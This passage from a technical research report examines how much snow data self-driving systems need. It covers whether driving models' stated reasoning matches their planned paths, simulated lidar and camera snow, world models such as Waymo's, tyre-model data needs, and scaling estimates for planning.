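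Outside researchers found much less agreement between stated actions and planned paths. In Wagner and colleagues' test, Alpamayo 2 carried out all its stated actions in only 14 per cent of scenes. For eight of the ten models tested, a simple motion program that followed the stated actions scored higher than the model's planned path. For both Alpamayo models, the planned path was better.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, found that when Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning gave a move to the left or right, the path went that way in 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as a coin toss would predict. They also changed the decision in the model's reasoning and measured how far the path moved, beyond the effect of rewording alone. This shift was about a fifth of the shift caused by blanking out the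 cameras.

In *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a stronger link in the same model. They placed Alpamayo 1.5 on an empty simulated road and replaced its reasoning with a warning about a car. After 5.9 seconds, it had travelled 20 metres less than usual. For another model, ORION, the meaning of the text hardly mattered. Repeating the word "depicts" shortened its planned path nearly twice as much as a sensible explanation for braking did.

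The two results for Alpamayo may be compatible. Nguyen and colleagues found that the written reasoning had more influence when the visual evidence was weaker. They used the CARLA simulator, whose graphics were unfamiliar to the model, so they treat the size of the effect as an upper limit. Heavy snow also makes images unfamiliar, so the written reasoning might matter more in a blizzard than on a clear day.

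A model's written reasoning would help only if it were right. On an empty road in the CARLA simulator, Alpamayo 1.5 described speed bumps and animals that weren't there and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished every time.

Poor images seem to make these models less accurate. *Lost in Fog* (2026) added disturbances to Alpamayo-R1's camera input. As the noise increased, the share of paths with an error of more than 5 metres rose from 18.8 to 70.6 per cent. When a disturbance changed the model's explanation, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it didn't. A severe disturbance probably affects both, so this doesn't prove that the explanation determines the path. A sudden change of explanation could still be a useful signal to slow down.

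The few results that mention snow directly are mixed at best. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) tested another reasoning planner on six kinds of rare scene. The planner had its second-worst results in low visibility, and in rain and snow it missed small obstacles and had trouble with blurred lane edges.

A model can also give the right answer in snow without using the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) asked general vision-language models whether a driver should take precautions such as reducing speed, then changed the weather in the picture. PaliGemma's answers changed with the weather, but Moondream gave the same answer in clear air, fog, rain and snow. Moondream tended to say yes to any precaution, so it would have looked competent on a test made up entirely of snow scenes, even though it was right in only 36.6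 per cent of clear ones.

### What the optimistic case still lacks

The optimistic argument is that a large enough model, trained on broad enough data, will need little or no data from snowy driving. The ACDC results support much of this for recognising roads and vehicles in moderate snow. Grip is harder to learn this way because photographs don't record friction, and a thin layer of snow looks much the same over asphalt as over ice. To learn how a car brakes and turns on each surface, a model needs recordings of how vehicles moved, and web images and text contain few of those.

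Tesla describes version 15 of FSD as a larger model and a major advance on earlier versions, but there appear to be no independent measurements of how it drives in snow. A fair test would compare how often supervising drivers had to step in with the old and new versions on the same snowy roads. Even a clear improvement would not show that the model's size was responsible, because a new version normally also comes with new training data.

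## Can simulated snow stand in for real snow?

Simulated snow can replace some of the real snow data in a training set, but there is no published evidence that it can replace all of it. In the best lidar results, adding synthetic snow scans to a small real set helped about half as much as adding the same number of real scans. The benefit for cameras has been much smaller. Developers also train models to drive in simulated snow, but hardly anyone has compared the results with real winter driving.

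### Adding snowflakes to a lidar scan

The most direct method takes a real scan from clear weather and calculates what each laser pulse would have hit in falling snow. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, scatter virtual snowflakes around the sensor, with their number and sizes depending on the snowfall rate. For each pulse, the program finds the flakes in the beam and the share of the beam's width that each one blocks. The strength of an echo is then roughly proportional to

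ρs / R²

where ρ is the object's reflectivity, s its share of the beam and R its distance. The simulated lidar keeps only the strongest echo. If that comes from a flake, the real object disappears from the scan and a false point appears in front of it.

Nearby flakes can easily produce the strongest echo. The simulated beam is 15 millimetres wide at 5 metres, so a flake 1.5 millimetres across fills a tenth of its width. With the team's snow reflectivity of 0.9, the flake's echo is 90 times as strong as the echo from a dark car 50 metres away that reflects 10 per cent of the light. Measuring by width exaggerates the effect, because the flake fills only 1 per cent of the beam's area, but its echo would still be nine times as strong if measured by area.

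Hahner and colleagues also simulate wet roads, which reflect much of the light away from the sensor, so points on the road vanish. They trained seven object detectors on clear scans from the See Through Fog dataset, with simulated snow added to one in ten, and tested them on real snow. They scored the detectors by average precision, which rises as a detector finds more objects and raises fewer false alarms, up to a maximum of 100.

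Training with simulated snow raised the car detection score of the best detector, PV-RCNN, from 39.7 to 41.8 in heavy snowfall. The other six detectors gained between 0.5 and 1.5 points. When trained without simulated snow, PV-RCNN scored 45.4 on clear scans, so the simulation closed about 2 points of the nearly 6-point gap between heavy snow and clear weather. Most cars 50 to 80 metres away remained undetected, and the score at that range rose only from 8.0 to 8.9.

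The simulation has to match the weather. Training on simulated fog instead of snow lowered PV-RCNN's score in heavy snow to 38.2. Filtering the snowflakes out of the scans lowered it to 38.6, because the filter also removed some points from real objects.

### ReaLiTy and LADS

A lidar also records the strength, or intensity, of each echo, which helps a detector distinguish materials such as metal and vegetation. Physical formulas often get this intensity wrong in snow. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (Anand, Lohani and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a formula for the positions of the points and a neural network for their intensity.

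The conversion program ReaLiTy first applies a physical model from *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021), which removes distant points and adds false ones near the sensor. It then turns the scan into an image that records each point's distance, the angle at which the laser hit the surface and the material's reflectivity. A generator network predicts the intensities from this image.

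Three requirements guide the generator's training. A second network tries to distinguish the generated intensities from real ones, and the generator adjusts until this becomes difficult. Another generator converts the result back, and the outcome must resemble the original scan. Finally, the intensities must stay close to the physical estimate

I = (ρ cos θ / R)·e^(−2αR)

where θ is the angle at which the laser hits the surface, measured from the perpendicular, and α is how much light the snow removes per metre.

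LADS is the resulting collection of snowy and rainy versions of three existing datasets, two recorded on real roads and one simulated. Each converted scan corresponds to one original scan, so the original labels marking the cars still apply. Researchers can also compare a detector's output on the same street with and without snow.

To test the synthetic snow, the team trained PV-RCNN on 4,000 scans at a time and evaluated it on real snow scans from CADC, the Canadian dataset. The table gives average precision for 3D boxes. A detection counts only if its box and the true box share at least 70 per cent of the total volume they cover.

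| Training scans | Cars | Pedestrians | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear KITTI | 6.8 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| KITTI with synthetic snow | 28.4 | 25.8 | 27.4 |
| Half clear KITTI, half real snow | 32.6 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| Half synthetic snow, half real snow | 39.5 | 34.9 | 37.8 |
| Real snow | 47.9 | 41.6 | 44.3 |

Synthetic snow closed 53 per cent of the gap between clear and real snow data for cars, 48 per cent for pedestrians and 58 per cent for trucks. Starting from nuScenes instead of KITTI gave similar results and raised the score for cars from 5.9 to 26.4.

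However, much of that gap probably has little to do with snow. In Hahner and colleagues' test, PV-RCNN trained only on clear scans still scored 39.7 in heavy snow, because the training and test scans came from the same dataset. Here it scored 6.8. CADC's snow may have been worse, but KITTI and CADC also differ in the ways described earlier, including their lidars. CADC's recordings come from only three days, so the detector trained on real snow was probably tested on storms that were also in its training data.

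ReaLiTy may therefore have helped partly by making KITTI's intensities look like those of CADC's lidar. Converting KITTI's scans to CADC's sensor without adding snow would show how much this helped. ReaLiTy can convert between sensors, but Anand and colleagues give only visual examples, with no detection scores.

This kind of synthetic snow also depends on recordings of real snow. In a companion paper, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the same team trained an earlier version of the generator on 5,000 real CADC scans. Those scans needed no labels, so the method saves labelling work.

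The companion paper also compares synthetic scans directly with real ones. With 2,000 real snow scans, PV-RCNN scored 29.6 for cars. Adding 2,000 synthetic scans raised the score to 37.7, while adding 2,000 more real ones raised it to 45.2. The synthetic scans therefore produced about half the gain of the real ones, and the proportion was similar for pedestrians and trucks. Synthetic scans whose intensities came from the physical formula alone added less than a point for cars, but about 3 points for pedestrians and 7 for trucks.

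In that experiment, both the streets and the snow were simulated. A detector trained on these scans without any real ones scored 6.0 for cars, compared with 28.4 for training on synthetic snow added to real KITTI streets. The two experiments are not perfectly comparable, since training on 4,000 real scans scored 45.2 in one and 47.9 in the other, but a difference of over 20 points is hard to attribute to chance. Using real streets seems to matter a good deal, even with synthetic snow.

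### Turning clear photographs into snowy ones

A camera image is harder to convert because snow changes colours, textures and light across the whole scene. Shapiro and colleagues, whose results with real bad-weather images are described earlier, built a pipeline at Bosch to do this conversion.

The researchers began in the CARLA simulator, where they recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in a clear scene and replayed the scene in fog, rain or darkness. This gave them pairs of images that differed only in weather or lighting. CARLA doesn't include snow, so they added it with a diffusion model. They gave the model a map of what each pixel showed and a prompt such as "snowy scene, lots of snowflakes blowing".

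Diffusion models can distort small objects or invent new ones, so the team blended each painted image with the CARLA original. Buildings and vegetation came mostly from the painted version, and cars and traffic lights almost entirely from the original. The team then trained a translation network to turn clear-weather images into bad-weather ones and applied it to real clear-weather photographs from ACDC, the Swiss dataset. The translated photographs kept their original labels.

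For the final training set, they combined three kinds of synthetic image: the translation network's output, CARLA images altered by diffusion, and photographs with simple edits. To imitate snow, the simple edits bleached bright areas, drew flakes on top and reduced the colour. The translation network used for this set was trained directly on CARLA's pairs, without the diffusion step, so the synthetic snow apparently came from the other two kinds of image.

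After training on this set, the Rein model scored 78.57 per cent on ACDC's bad-weather test images, using the overlap measure described earlier. The training used no labelled bad-weather photographs, although the team matched colours to 20 unlabelled ones for each condition. The adapted vision model SoMA had already reached 78.8 per cent without any ACDC images, so the result does not show that synthetic weather is necessary.

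Shapiro and colleagues also report that training on their images closed 42 per cent of the gap to training on real bad-weather data. They measured this on ACDC's validation images, which also include clear weather.

| Added to clear ACDC images | Fog | Rain | Night | Snow | Clear | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.48 | 78.65 | 57.81 | 76.97 | 78.57 | 75.09 |
| Simple edits | 83.32 | 79.51 | 60.61 | 77.79 | 78.20 | 75.86 |
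| Full synthetic set | 83.35 | 78.98 | 60.48 | 77.85 | 81.72 | 76.48 |
| Real bad weather | 85.53 | 82.35 | 62.12 | 82.54 | 78.82 | 78.27 |

The largest gain was in clear weather. Across the four bad conditions, the score rose only from 75.1 to 75.5. In snow, the synthetic set scored only 0.06 points higher than the simple edits and closed 16 per cent of the gap to real data, compared with 62 per cent at night.

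These results give little reason to prefer an elaborate image generator to simple edits for snow, at least when starting from a strong pretrained model. Results for fog are also discouraging. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) found that a detector trained on clear images did slightly better in real fog than detectors trained only on synthetic fog.

### Driving in a game engine

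Converted scans and photographs can train perception, but they don't let a model control a vehicle. A simulator based on a game engine uses physical rules to calculate how the vehicle moves as the model steers, brakes or skids, and it generates what the sensors would record. Developers can therefore use it for reinforcement learning and closed-loop tests.

Simulating snow in CARLA takes extra work. *VLM-CASE* (2026) lays a texture of snow and slush over the road and lowers the friction coefficient to 0.2, compared with 0.4 for wet roads and 0.8 for dry ones. Developers set the road's appearance and friction separately, so they have to make the two match. A model trained this way could learn that a white road always has a friction coefficient of 0.2. On a real white road with a coefficient of 0.1, the car would need twice the braking distance the model predicted.

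*EViDS* (2026) links the driving simulator CARLA to CarSim, which simulates vehicle motion. Each patch of road has both an appearance and a friction value, and the combined simulation looks up the friction value under each tyre. One wheel can therefore be on ice while the other three are on asphalt, as often happens in winter. Someone still has to choose realistic friction values and decide where to put the ice.

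*Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) used reinforcement learning in one such simulator, CARLA, to train driving policies to keep their lane on snowy roads. The team also tested the policies in CARLA, on the same four maps used for training, so the results are weak evidence of how the policies would perform on real roads.

### The Waymo World Model

A world model removes the need to build each street by hand. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which it built on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and Waymo expects that training to help its model simulate situations its own cars have never recorded.

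Ordinary videos contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to turn what it had learned from them into both camera images and 3D lidar output for Waymo's own sensors. The company does not describe this training in detail, but it presumably used drives on which Waymo's cars had recorded both kinds of data.

Engineers can control a simulation by changing how the Waymo car drives, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing the time of day and weather in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation with camera and lidar output, and Waymo's examples include one from Norway. That could be useful for blizzards, because people have filmed far more of them than robotaxis have driven through.

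Waymo's demonstrations include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, snow around palm trees on a tropical street, a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant, but none of the captions describes a blizzard. The scenes show that the model can produce varied and convincing images, but not that training or testing on them improves Waymo's driving. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* points out that the announcement contained no benchmark results or independent evaluations. None appear to have been published by early December.

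Google introduced a newer version of Genie, Genie 4, in late October, according to *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026). *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can still drift over time. In a driving simulation, a snowbank that changed shape from one second to the next could train a model to misjudge where it is safe to drive.

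Other groups have found some evidence that generated video can help perception. *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025) reports better detection and tracking after adding synthetic samples amounting to less than 2 per cent of the data. But its method inserts 3D objects into driving scenes, which is a different problem from changing the weather.

### Convincing images and wrong physics

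The main objection to all these methods is that a generator can reproduce only the kinds of snow it has learned or been programmed to produce. A simulated image can also look convincing and still be wrong in other ways. *FogDrive* (2026) found that two standard measures of image quality did not predict how useful foggy images were for object detection.

World models are particularly weak at simulating lidar because web videos can teach them what a whiteout looks like, but not what Waymo's lidar would record in one. If Waymo's cars have recorded few whiteouts, the model has to extrapolate from lighter snow. Its simulated camera images could then be realistic while its simulated lidar data showed a pedestrian whom a real sensor would have missed.

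Methods that convert clear-weather recordings into snowy ones also keep other road users where they were, although snow on the ground would have changed where many of them drove or walked. Hahner and colleagues' simulation and ReaLiTy also omit ice on the sensor. A model trained only on such data would learn to recognise traffic through snow from examples in which people drive and walk as they do on clear roads.

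Common tests can miss these errors. *WorldLens* (2025) runs existing perception models on generated videos and treats a drop in their scores as a sign of poor quality. For snow, a small drop could be a bad sign, because real heavy snow makes perception worse. The generated scene should cause about as many mistakes as a real one, and the same kinds.

Supporters of simulation can reply that even a small real sample is enough to find many of these faults. The self-driving company Waabi argues that the most direct way to check a simulator is to drive the same scenario in simulation and in reality and compare what the vehicle does. Suppose a simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 49 metres with a friction coefficient of 0.2, but real tests on packed snow average 60 metres. The developer can then lower the coefficient to about 0.16 in every simulated drive on that surface.

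Waymo uses closed courses to test how its cars respond when they lose traction on ice, and simulation to continue its winter work after the snow melts. For perception, *S2R-Bench* (2025) compares simulated and real sensor faults in light snow, moderate snow and fog, and after snowfall.

Simulation also lets developers change one factor at a time. On a real road, heavier snowfall usually comes with dimmer light, thinner traffic and slower driving. In a simulator, a developer can keep the street and the pedestrian the same and increase only the snowfall until the detector misses the pedestrian. Gamerdinger and colleagues varied a single factor by generating their snowy rural roads both with and without roadside posts.

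The real sample still limits how far the correction can go. Braking tests on packed snow provide little information about black ice, and tests on a closed course provide none about how other drivers behave. A few recordings from a different storm may reveal more about what the simulator has left out than thousands of simulated variations on a storm the developer has already measured.

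## How much blizzard data does each part of the system need?

The parts of a driving system need very different amounts of data. A model of tyre grip can adapt to new tyres with about three minutes of driving. An object detector improves a great deal with half an hour to a few hours of bad-weather recordings. A planner that copies human drivers may need hundreds of hours to halve its error in one rare kind of situation. Few of the experiments behind these figures took place in heavy snow. The figures also describe the data needed to improve a system, and proving that it is safe is a separate problem.

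### Recognising objects and lanes

In *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026) fine-tuned YOLOv8, an object detector fast enough to run in a car. Their images cover 25 combinations of route, weather and light. They kept two images a second from each of the car's five cameras, which gave 156,345 images from about 4.3 hours of driving.

People labelled only the 750 test images. For the rest, the team used SAM3, a much larger model that is too slow for a car, to draw a box around each road user, then trained YOLOv8 on those boxes. YOLOv8's average score in difficult weather and light rose from 34.2 to 50.2 out of 100, compared with 56.1 for SAM3.

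Snow accounts for four of the 25 combinations. If each route's images were divided evenly among its conditions, about 25,000 images show snow, from about 40 minutes of driving. The team gives exact gains for fog and direct sunlight but shows the gains for snow only on a chart.

Much of the overall gain may have little to do with weather. The largest gain, 32.7 points, was in direct sunlight on residential streets, so YOLOv8 probably also adapted to this car's cameras and to the way SAM3 draws boxes. The test images came from the same drives as the training images, and were often taken within half a second of one, so the gain would presumably be smaller in another town's snow.

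Automatic labeling takes much less work than labeling by hand, which took 3.3 hours per image for ACDC, the Swiss bad-weather dataset. But if SAM3 misses a pedestrian in the snow, YOLOv8 learns to treat her as background. Co-DETR, another large detector in the study, did better than SAM3 in snow, averaging 55.8 on the four snow routes against 53.8.

Gohari and colleagues compared results only before and after fine-tuning, so their study can't show how the benefit changes with the amount of data. Neither can the ACDC experiment by Shapiro and colleagues, in which a training set with 400 snow images closed about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score in snow.

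The lidar experiments by Anand and colleagues come closer to showing how detection improves with more snow data. They kept the training set at 4,000 scans and replaced clear scans with real snow scans from CADC, the Canadian dataset. For cars, the first 2,000 snow scans raised the score by 25.8 points and the next 2,000 by 15.3. The gain for pedestrians fell only slightly, from 16.2 points to 14.2, which suggests that the detector still needed more examples. CADC's 7,000 labelled scans come from 55 minutes of driving, so 4,000 scans represent about half an hour.

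In the same results, doubling the snow scans from 2,000 to 4,000 moved the detector's score for cars from 67.4 points below perfect to 52.1 points below. If every further doubling cut the gap by the same proportion, halving the remaining 52.1 points would take about 26,000 scans in total, nearly four times as many as CADC has labelled. Two results are far too few to make this rough projection reliable, and the detector was trained and tested on the same three days of snow. The projection still shows how quickly the need for data can grow after the first easy gains.

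The amount of data needed also depends on the detector's design. In Gamerdinger and colleagues' tests on simulated rural roads, the lane detector SCNN recovered most of its image accuracy in heavy snow after training on about 24,000 winter frames. Another detector, UFLD, scored 0.62 out of 1 without any snow data and 0.64 after winter training. The researchers explain that the simulated roads always had two lanes of fixed width, and UFLD had learned this layout from the summer images. Relying on that layout would cause errors on a road with three lanes.

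Snow on the ground and snow in the air may need separate data. After winter training, a camera detector scored 0.74 at locating roadside posts in heavy snow cover. When researchers added artificial snowflakes to both the training and test images, its score fell to 0.12. The best lidar detector's score barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.72.

### A few minutes for the tyres

Tyre models need much less data because engineers already know roughly how tyre forces behave. A tyre produces sideways force when it points slightly away from its direction of travel, and the angle between the two is called the slip angle. As the slip angle grows, the force rises, peaks and then falls as the tyre slides. The friction coefficient limits the peak force.

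Djeumou, Goh and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Drifting with 3 Minutes of Data via Learned Tire Models*, built this shape into their models. One version gives the force at slip angle α as

a₁ + a₂·e^(−a₃|α|)·tanh(a₄(α − a₅))

The tanh term makes the force rise and level off, and the exponential makes it fall again beyond the peak. A small neural network sets the five values a₁ to a₅ from the car's speed, its rate of turn and, for the front tyres, how far it is sliding sideways. The front-tyre network has about 47 adjustable parameters, compared with millions in a typical image network. During training, a penalty discourages peak forces that differ from a rough estimate of the available grip.

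The built-in shape helps because it rules out most of the wrong answers. Suppose a model has force readings at slip angles of 2, 4, 8 and 15 degrees. A network with no assumptions about the shape could fit those four points with a three-peaked curve and would need many more readings to correct the mistake. A curve that must rise to one peak and then fall can vary much less between the readings.

The team tested the model on a Toyota Supra that drifted around a figure of eight by itself. After they changed the rear tyres, a safety driver drove the car around a test area for about three minutes, with the tyres sometimes gripping and sometimes sliding. Training the model on this data took less than 15 seconds on a laptop. The car's root-mean-square distance from its intended path was 0.27 metres with the new model and 2.02 metres with a conventional tyre model. The safety driver ended the run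 with the conventional model early because he was uncomfortable.

The comparison somewhat favours the new model because the team didn't retune the conventional one for the new tyres. Retuning would probably not have eliminated the difference, though, since on the original tyres the new model's error was 0.40 metres and the conventional model's was 1.77 metres. More importantly for blizzards, the tests took place in summer, and the driver deliberately spent the three minutes at or near the limit of grip.

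Snow also comes in many forms. If a developer needed three minutes of data for each combination of six surfaces, such as slush, packed snow and polished ice, and four kinds of tyre, the total would be 72 minutes. That is still very little for a driving dataset, although changes in temperature would add more cases. In *One Model to Drift Them All*, Djeumou, Lew and colleagues (2025) later trained a single model that could drift a Supra and a Lexus on different tyres and in different road conditions, so a developer may not need a separate model for every combination.

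A little real ice data exists. *Inertial Steering and Motion Prediction of Tracked Vehicles on Low-Adherence Surfaces* (2026) fitted a standard tyre formula to a small tracked vehicle using 1.5 km of driving on an ice rink, which takes less than six minutes at the vehicle's top speed of 4.5 metres per second. The fitted model predicted the vehicle's position on ice much better than one that ignored sliding. A slow tracked vehicle is very different from a car on a highway, but the amount of data is of the same order as in the drifting study.

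A network can also learn the tyre curve from vehicle data alone, without assuming its shape, as in *Neural Network Tire Force Modeling for Automated Drifting* (2024). Models with fewer built-in assumptions probably need more data. *TOAST* (2022) used 70 minutes of driving, in 35 two-minute manoeuvres, to train an ordinary network to predict a car's motion at several levels of grip. That is more than twenty times as much data as the drifting study used, but the tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the physics alone.

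*Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022) put a physical vehicle model into the last hidden layer of a neural network. With limited training data, this network controlled the car much better on slippery surfaces than an ordinary network did. It could handle a friction coefficient of 0.45, but every controller in the test lost stability at 0.4, which is about twice the coefficient of packed snow.

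Developers can also keep a complete physical model and train a network only to correct it. If the physical model predicts a force of 3,000 newtons and the true force is 2,700, the network only has to learn the 300-newton difference. *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds such a correction to the calculated tyre forces and adjusts part of that correction as the vehicle drives. *Data-Driven Modeling and Correction of Vehicle Dynamics* (2025) uses scarce real measurements to correct a model already trained on plentiful approximate data.

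### One network for dry roads and snow

A car in winter may drive from asphalt onto snow and back within a minute, so its control system has to identify which tyre curve applies. Spielberg, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Vehicle Models for High-Performance Automated Driving*, trained one network on data from both surfaces. Popular Science's *Before self-driving cars can get safer, they need to push their limits* reports that the ice and snow data came from a track near the Arctic Circle, and the dry-surface data from Thunderhill, a racetrack in California.

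The network takes in a short history of the car's motion and controls. If the driver just turned the wheel and the car rotated less than it would on asphalt, the surface is probably slippery. After training on both surfaces, the network made suitable predictions for each without a separate estimate of friction. According to Spielberg (2022), in *IROS 2022 Spielberg Invited Talk*, a physical model with one average set of parameters did worst on the combined data. This is unsurprising because average grip matches neither surface.

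The 2019 study evaluated only the network's predictions on snow. The team tested its driving on a racetrack, where the system performed about as well as an existing automated controller and an experienced racing driver (Stanford News, 2019). Spielberg later used such a network to race on ice, and he reported in his talk that the car stayed within 20 centimetres of its path.

His thesis, *Leveraging learning for vehicle control at the limits of handling*, identifies a danger in this approach. The network makes its predictions with complete certainty, even in situations its training data doesn't cover. A network trained only on asphalt and packed snow could therefore be confidently wrong on wet ice.

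### Why ordinary winter driving reveals little about grip

Recording more ordinary driving is a slow way to get the data these models need. A car that brakes gently at 1 metre per second squared uses a friction coefficient of only about 0.1. This shows only that the road offers at least that much grip, as dry asphalt and most ice both do. The limit can be measured only when the tyre gets close to it, and sensible drivers stay well away from it in snow.

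*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (2026) presents a method for estimating friction along a route from a car's ordinary sensors. The method worked well in a simulation with aggressive driving and abrupt changes of surface. The paper predicts worse results from natural driving, because gentler manoeuvres produce fewer observations of the peak force. A few minutes of hard braking and sliding on a closed course may therefore be more useful for a tyre model than hundreds of hours of careful commuting.

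Once a controller has the right friction value, it may need no snow driving data. In the *VLM-CASE* simulations, two controllers without information about the snow each finished only 6 of 18 snow runs, leaving the lane in curves at every speed except the lowest. A third controller received input identifying the surface as snow, so it lowered its friction value, slowed before each curve and finished all 18 runs.

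The simulator used a single known friction coefficient for snow, μ = 0.2, whereas friction on real snowy roads varies and has to be estimated. The result still shows how a modular system can need less data. Once the system has an estimate of μ, it can calculate the maximum speed for a curve from the formula √(μgr) given earlier. An end-to-end model may have to learn that relationship from examples.

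Path error would have ranked the two controllers that failed above the one that succeeded. Their average sideways error was about 0.05 metres, compared with 0.20 metres for the successful controller, because each failed run ended when the car left the lane and so excluded the hardest driving. This matters for planning because the best evidence on how much data planning needs is measured in path error.

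### An estimate for planning

Nobody appears to have published a curve showing how a planner's error in snow falls as it is trained on more snow data. The closest substitute is the experiment described earlier, in which Zheng and colleagues added examples of two rare manoeuvres to 2 million demonstrations.

If the error follows a power law with exponent b, halving it takes 2^(1/b) times as many examples of the rare case, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/b) times as many. The exponent is 0.27 for turning off onto a side road and 0.20 for joining a main road, calculated from the actual numbers of examples over the whole range of each test. The first step alone gives slightly higher values, up to 0.28.

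If the steps are an exact doubling and quadrupling, as the team describes them, the exponents span a wider range, from 0.15 to 0.29. The table applies both ranges to a developer that starts with 1,000 snow clips. The clips would total 7.5 hours at 27 seconds each, the average length of Zheng and colleagues' demonstrations.

| Exponent b | Basis | Data needed to halve the error | Total hours | Data needed to cut the error to a tenth |
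|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | Steps as described | 11 times | 80 | 3,000 times |
| 0.28 | Actual counts | 12 times | 90 | 4,000 times |
| 0.20 | Actual counts | 30 times | 230 | 80,000 times |
| 0.15 | Steps as described | 110 times | 830 | 6 million times |

The better estimate from the experiment is 90 to 230 hours, because it uses the actual counts. The wider range of 80 to 830 hours may still reflect the uncertainty more fairly, since two manoeuvres can't show how much the exponent varies between situations. For joining a main road, the exponent fell from 0.22 in the first step to 0.18 in the second, and the lower value would put the total at about 350 hours.

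These estimates could be badly wrong for snow, which changes the camera image and the tyres' grip, because both manoeuvres concern only the layout of the road. The largest increase in the experiment was 4.4-fold, so even the estimate for halving the error goes well beyond the measurements. If the error has a floor, as Naumann and colleagues found for their planner, a tenfold reduction may be impossible with any amount of data. The scores measure distance from a human driver's path, so halving the error wouldn't necessarily halve the number of crashes.

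The hours are also easy to collect, because twenty cars could record 240 hours in two six-hour blizzards. Collecting a variety of storms could take much longer. If that variety matters most, and the original 1,000 clips came from five blizzards, twelve to thirty times as much data would mean recording 60 to 150 blizzards. The contiguous United States averages 13 blizzards a winter, so a fleet that recorded every one would need about 5 to 12 winters.

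Predicting how other people drive and walk in snow probably poses a similar problem, because their behaviour varies with the town and the storm. Here too, no one seems to have measured how accuracy changes as training data is added in steps.

### How a developer could find its own number

A developer with recordings from several dozen storms could estimate its own exponents instead of borrowing these. It would first set aside some whole storms for testing, so that no test clip comes from the same storm as a training clip. It would then train the same model on 5, 10, 20 and 40 of the remaining storms and measure the error each time. The result could depend heavily on which five storms are chosen, so the developer should repeat the smaller runs with different random selections.

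The next step is to fit a formula and use it to estimate how many storms would reduce the error to the target. The table shows an example with invented measurements and two formulas. One is a pure power law, and the other levels off at an error of 0.30.

| Storms in training | Measured error | Pure power law | Power law with a floor of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
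| 20 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 80 | not yet collected | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 160 | not yet collected | 0.43 | 0.46 |

Both formulas fit the four measurements to within 0.01, but they predict very different data needs. Reaching an error of 0.40 would take about 235 storms under the pure power law and 625 under the other formula. Reaching 0.30 would take about 1,160 storms under the power law, but no number would be enough under the other formula.

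The developer therefore shouldn't commit to either total. It can collect another 40 storms, measure the error and fit both formulas again. At 80 storms their predictions differ by only about 0.01, which may be less than the noise in the test. At 160 they differ by 0.03, so another round has a better chance of showing which formula is right. If the developer finds a floor early, it can spend the money on a heated lens or another sensor instead.

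Even the best formulas that Naumann and colleagues tried on ordinary driving data usually underestimated how much data their model needed, which suggests adding a margin to the estimate. A curve fitted to snow data would be based on fewer recordings and could be further off.

Each part of the system needs a separate curve for each kind of snow. A curve based mainly on flurries would predict little about performance in whiteouts. The target should come from the driving task. For a pedestrian detector, it might be the share of pedestrians detected while the car still has room to stop. That target is harder to reach on ice than on asphalt because the car must detect pedestrians from farther away.

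The table gives the current evidence for each part. Except for the tyre and vehicle models, the amounts are what is needed for a substantial improvement over a system trained mostly or entirely in clear weather.

| Part | Useful unit of data | Main evidence | Order of magnitude | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects by camera | Labelled images from different storms | Gohari and colleagues; Shapiro and colleagues | Hundreds to tens of thousands of images | Moderate for ordinary snow, low for whiteouts |
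| Detecting objects by lidar | Labelled scans from different storms | Anand and colleagues | Thousands of scans, or about half an hour | Low, because training and test scans share a dataset |
| Finding the lane | Labelled frames from different roads | Gamerdinger and colleagues | None to tens of thousands, depending on the sensor and design | Low, because all the frames are simulated |
| Modelling tyres on one surface | Minutes near the limit of grip | Djeumou and colleagues | A few minutes | High on dry asphalt, low on snow |
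| Modelling the vehicle on several surfaces | Minutes of varied manoeuvres on each surface | *TOAST* | About an hour | Low to moderate |
| Estimating grip while driving | Hard manoeuvres on known surfaces | *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* | Unknown | None |
| Predicting other road users | Storms in different towns | No stepwise study | Unknown | None |
| Planning | Hours of human driving from different storms | Zheng and colleagues | 80 to 830 hours to halve path error, starting from 7.5 | Low, because the evidence isn't from snow |

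## How can one tell whether a system has generalised or only memorised?

A developer can tell whether a system has generalised by testing it on storms, streets and vehicles that were not in its training data. Common ways of splitting data into training and test sets put parts of the same storm in both, so the test score partly measures memorisation. Even when the sets have no such overlap, a system can do well for the wrong reason, and developers need further tests to find out what it relies on.

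### How one storm ends up in both sets

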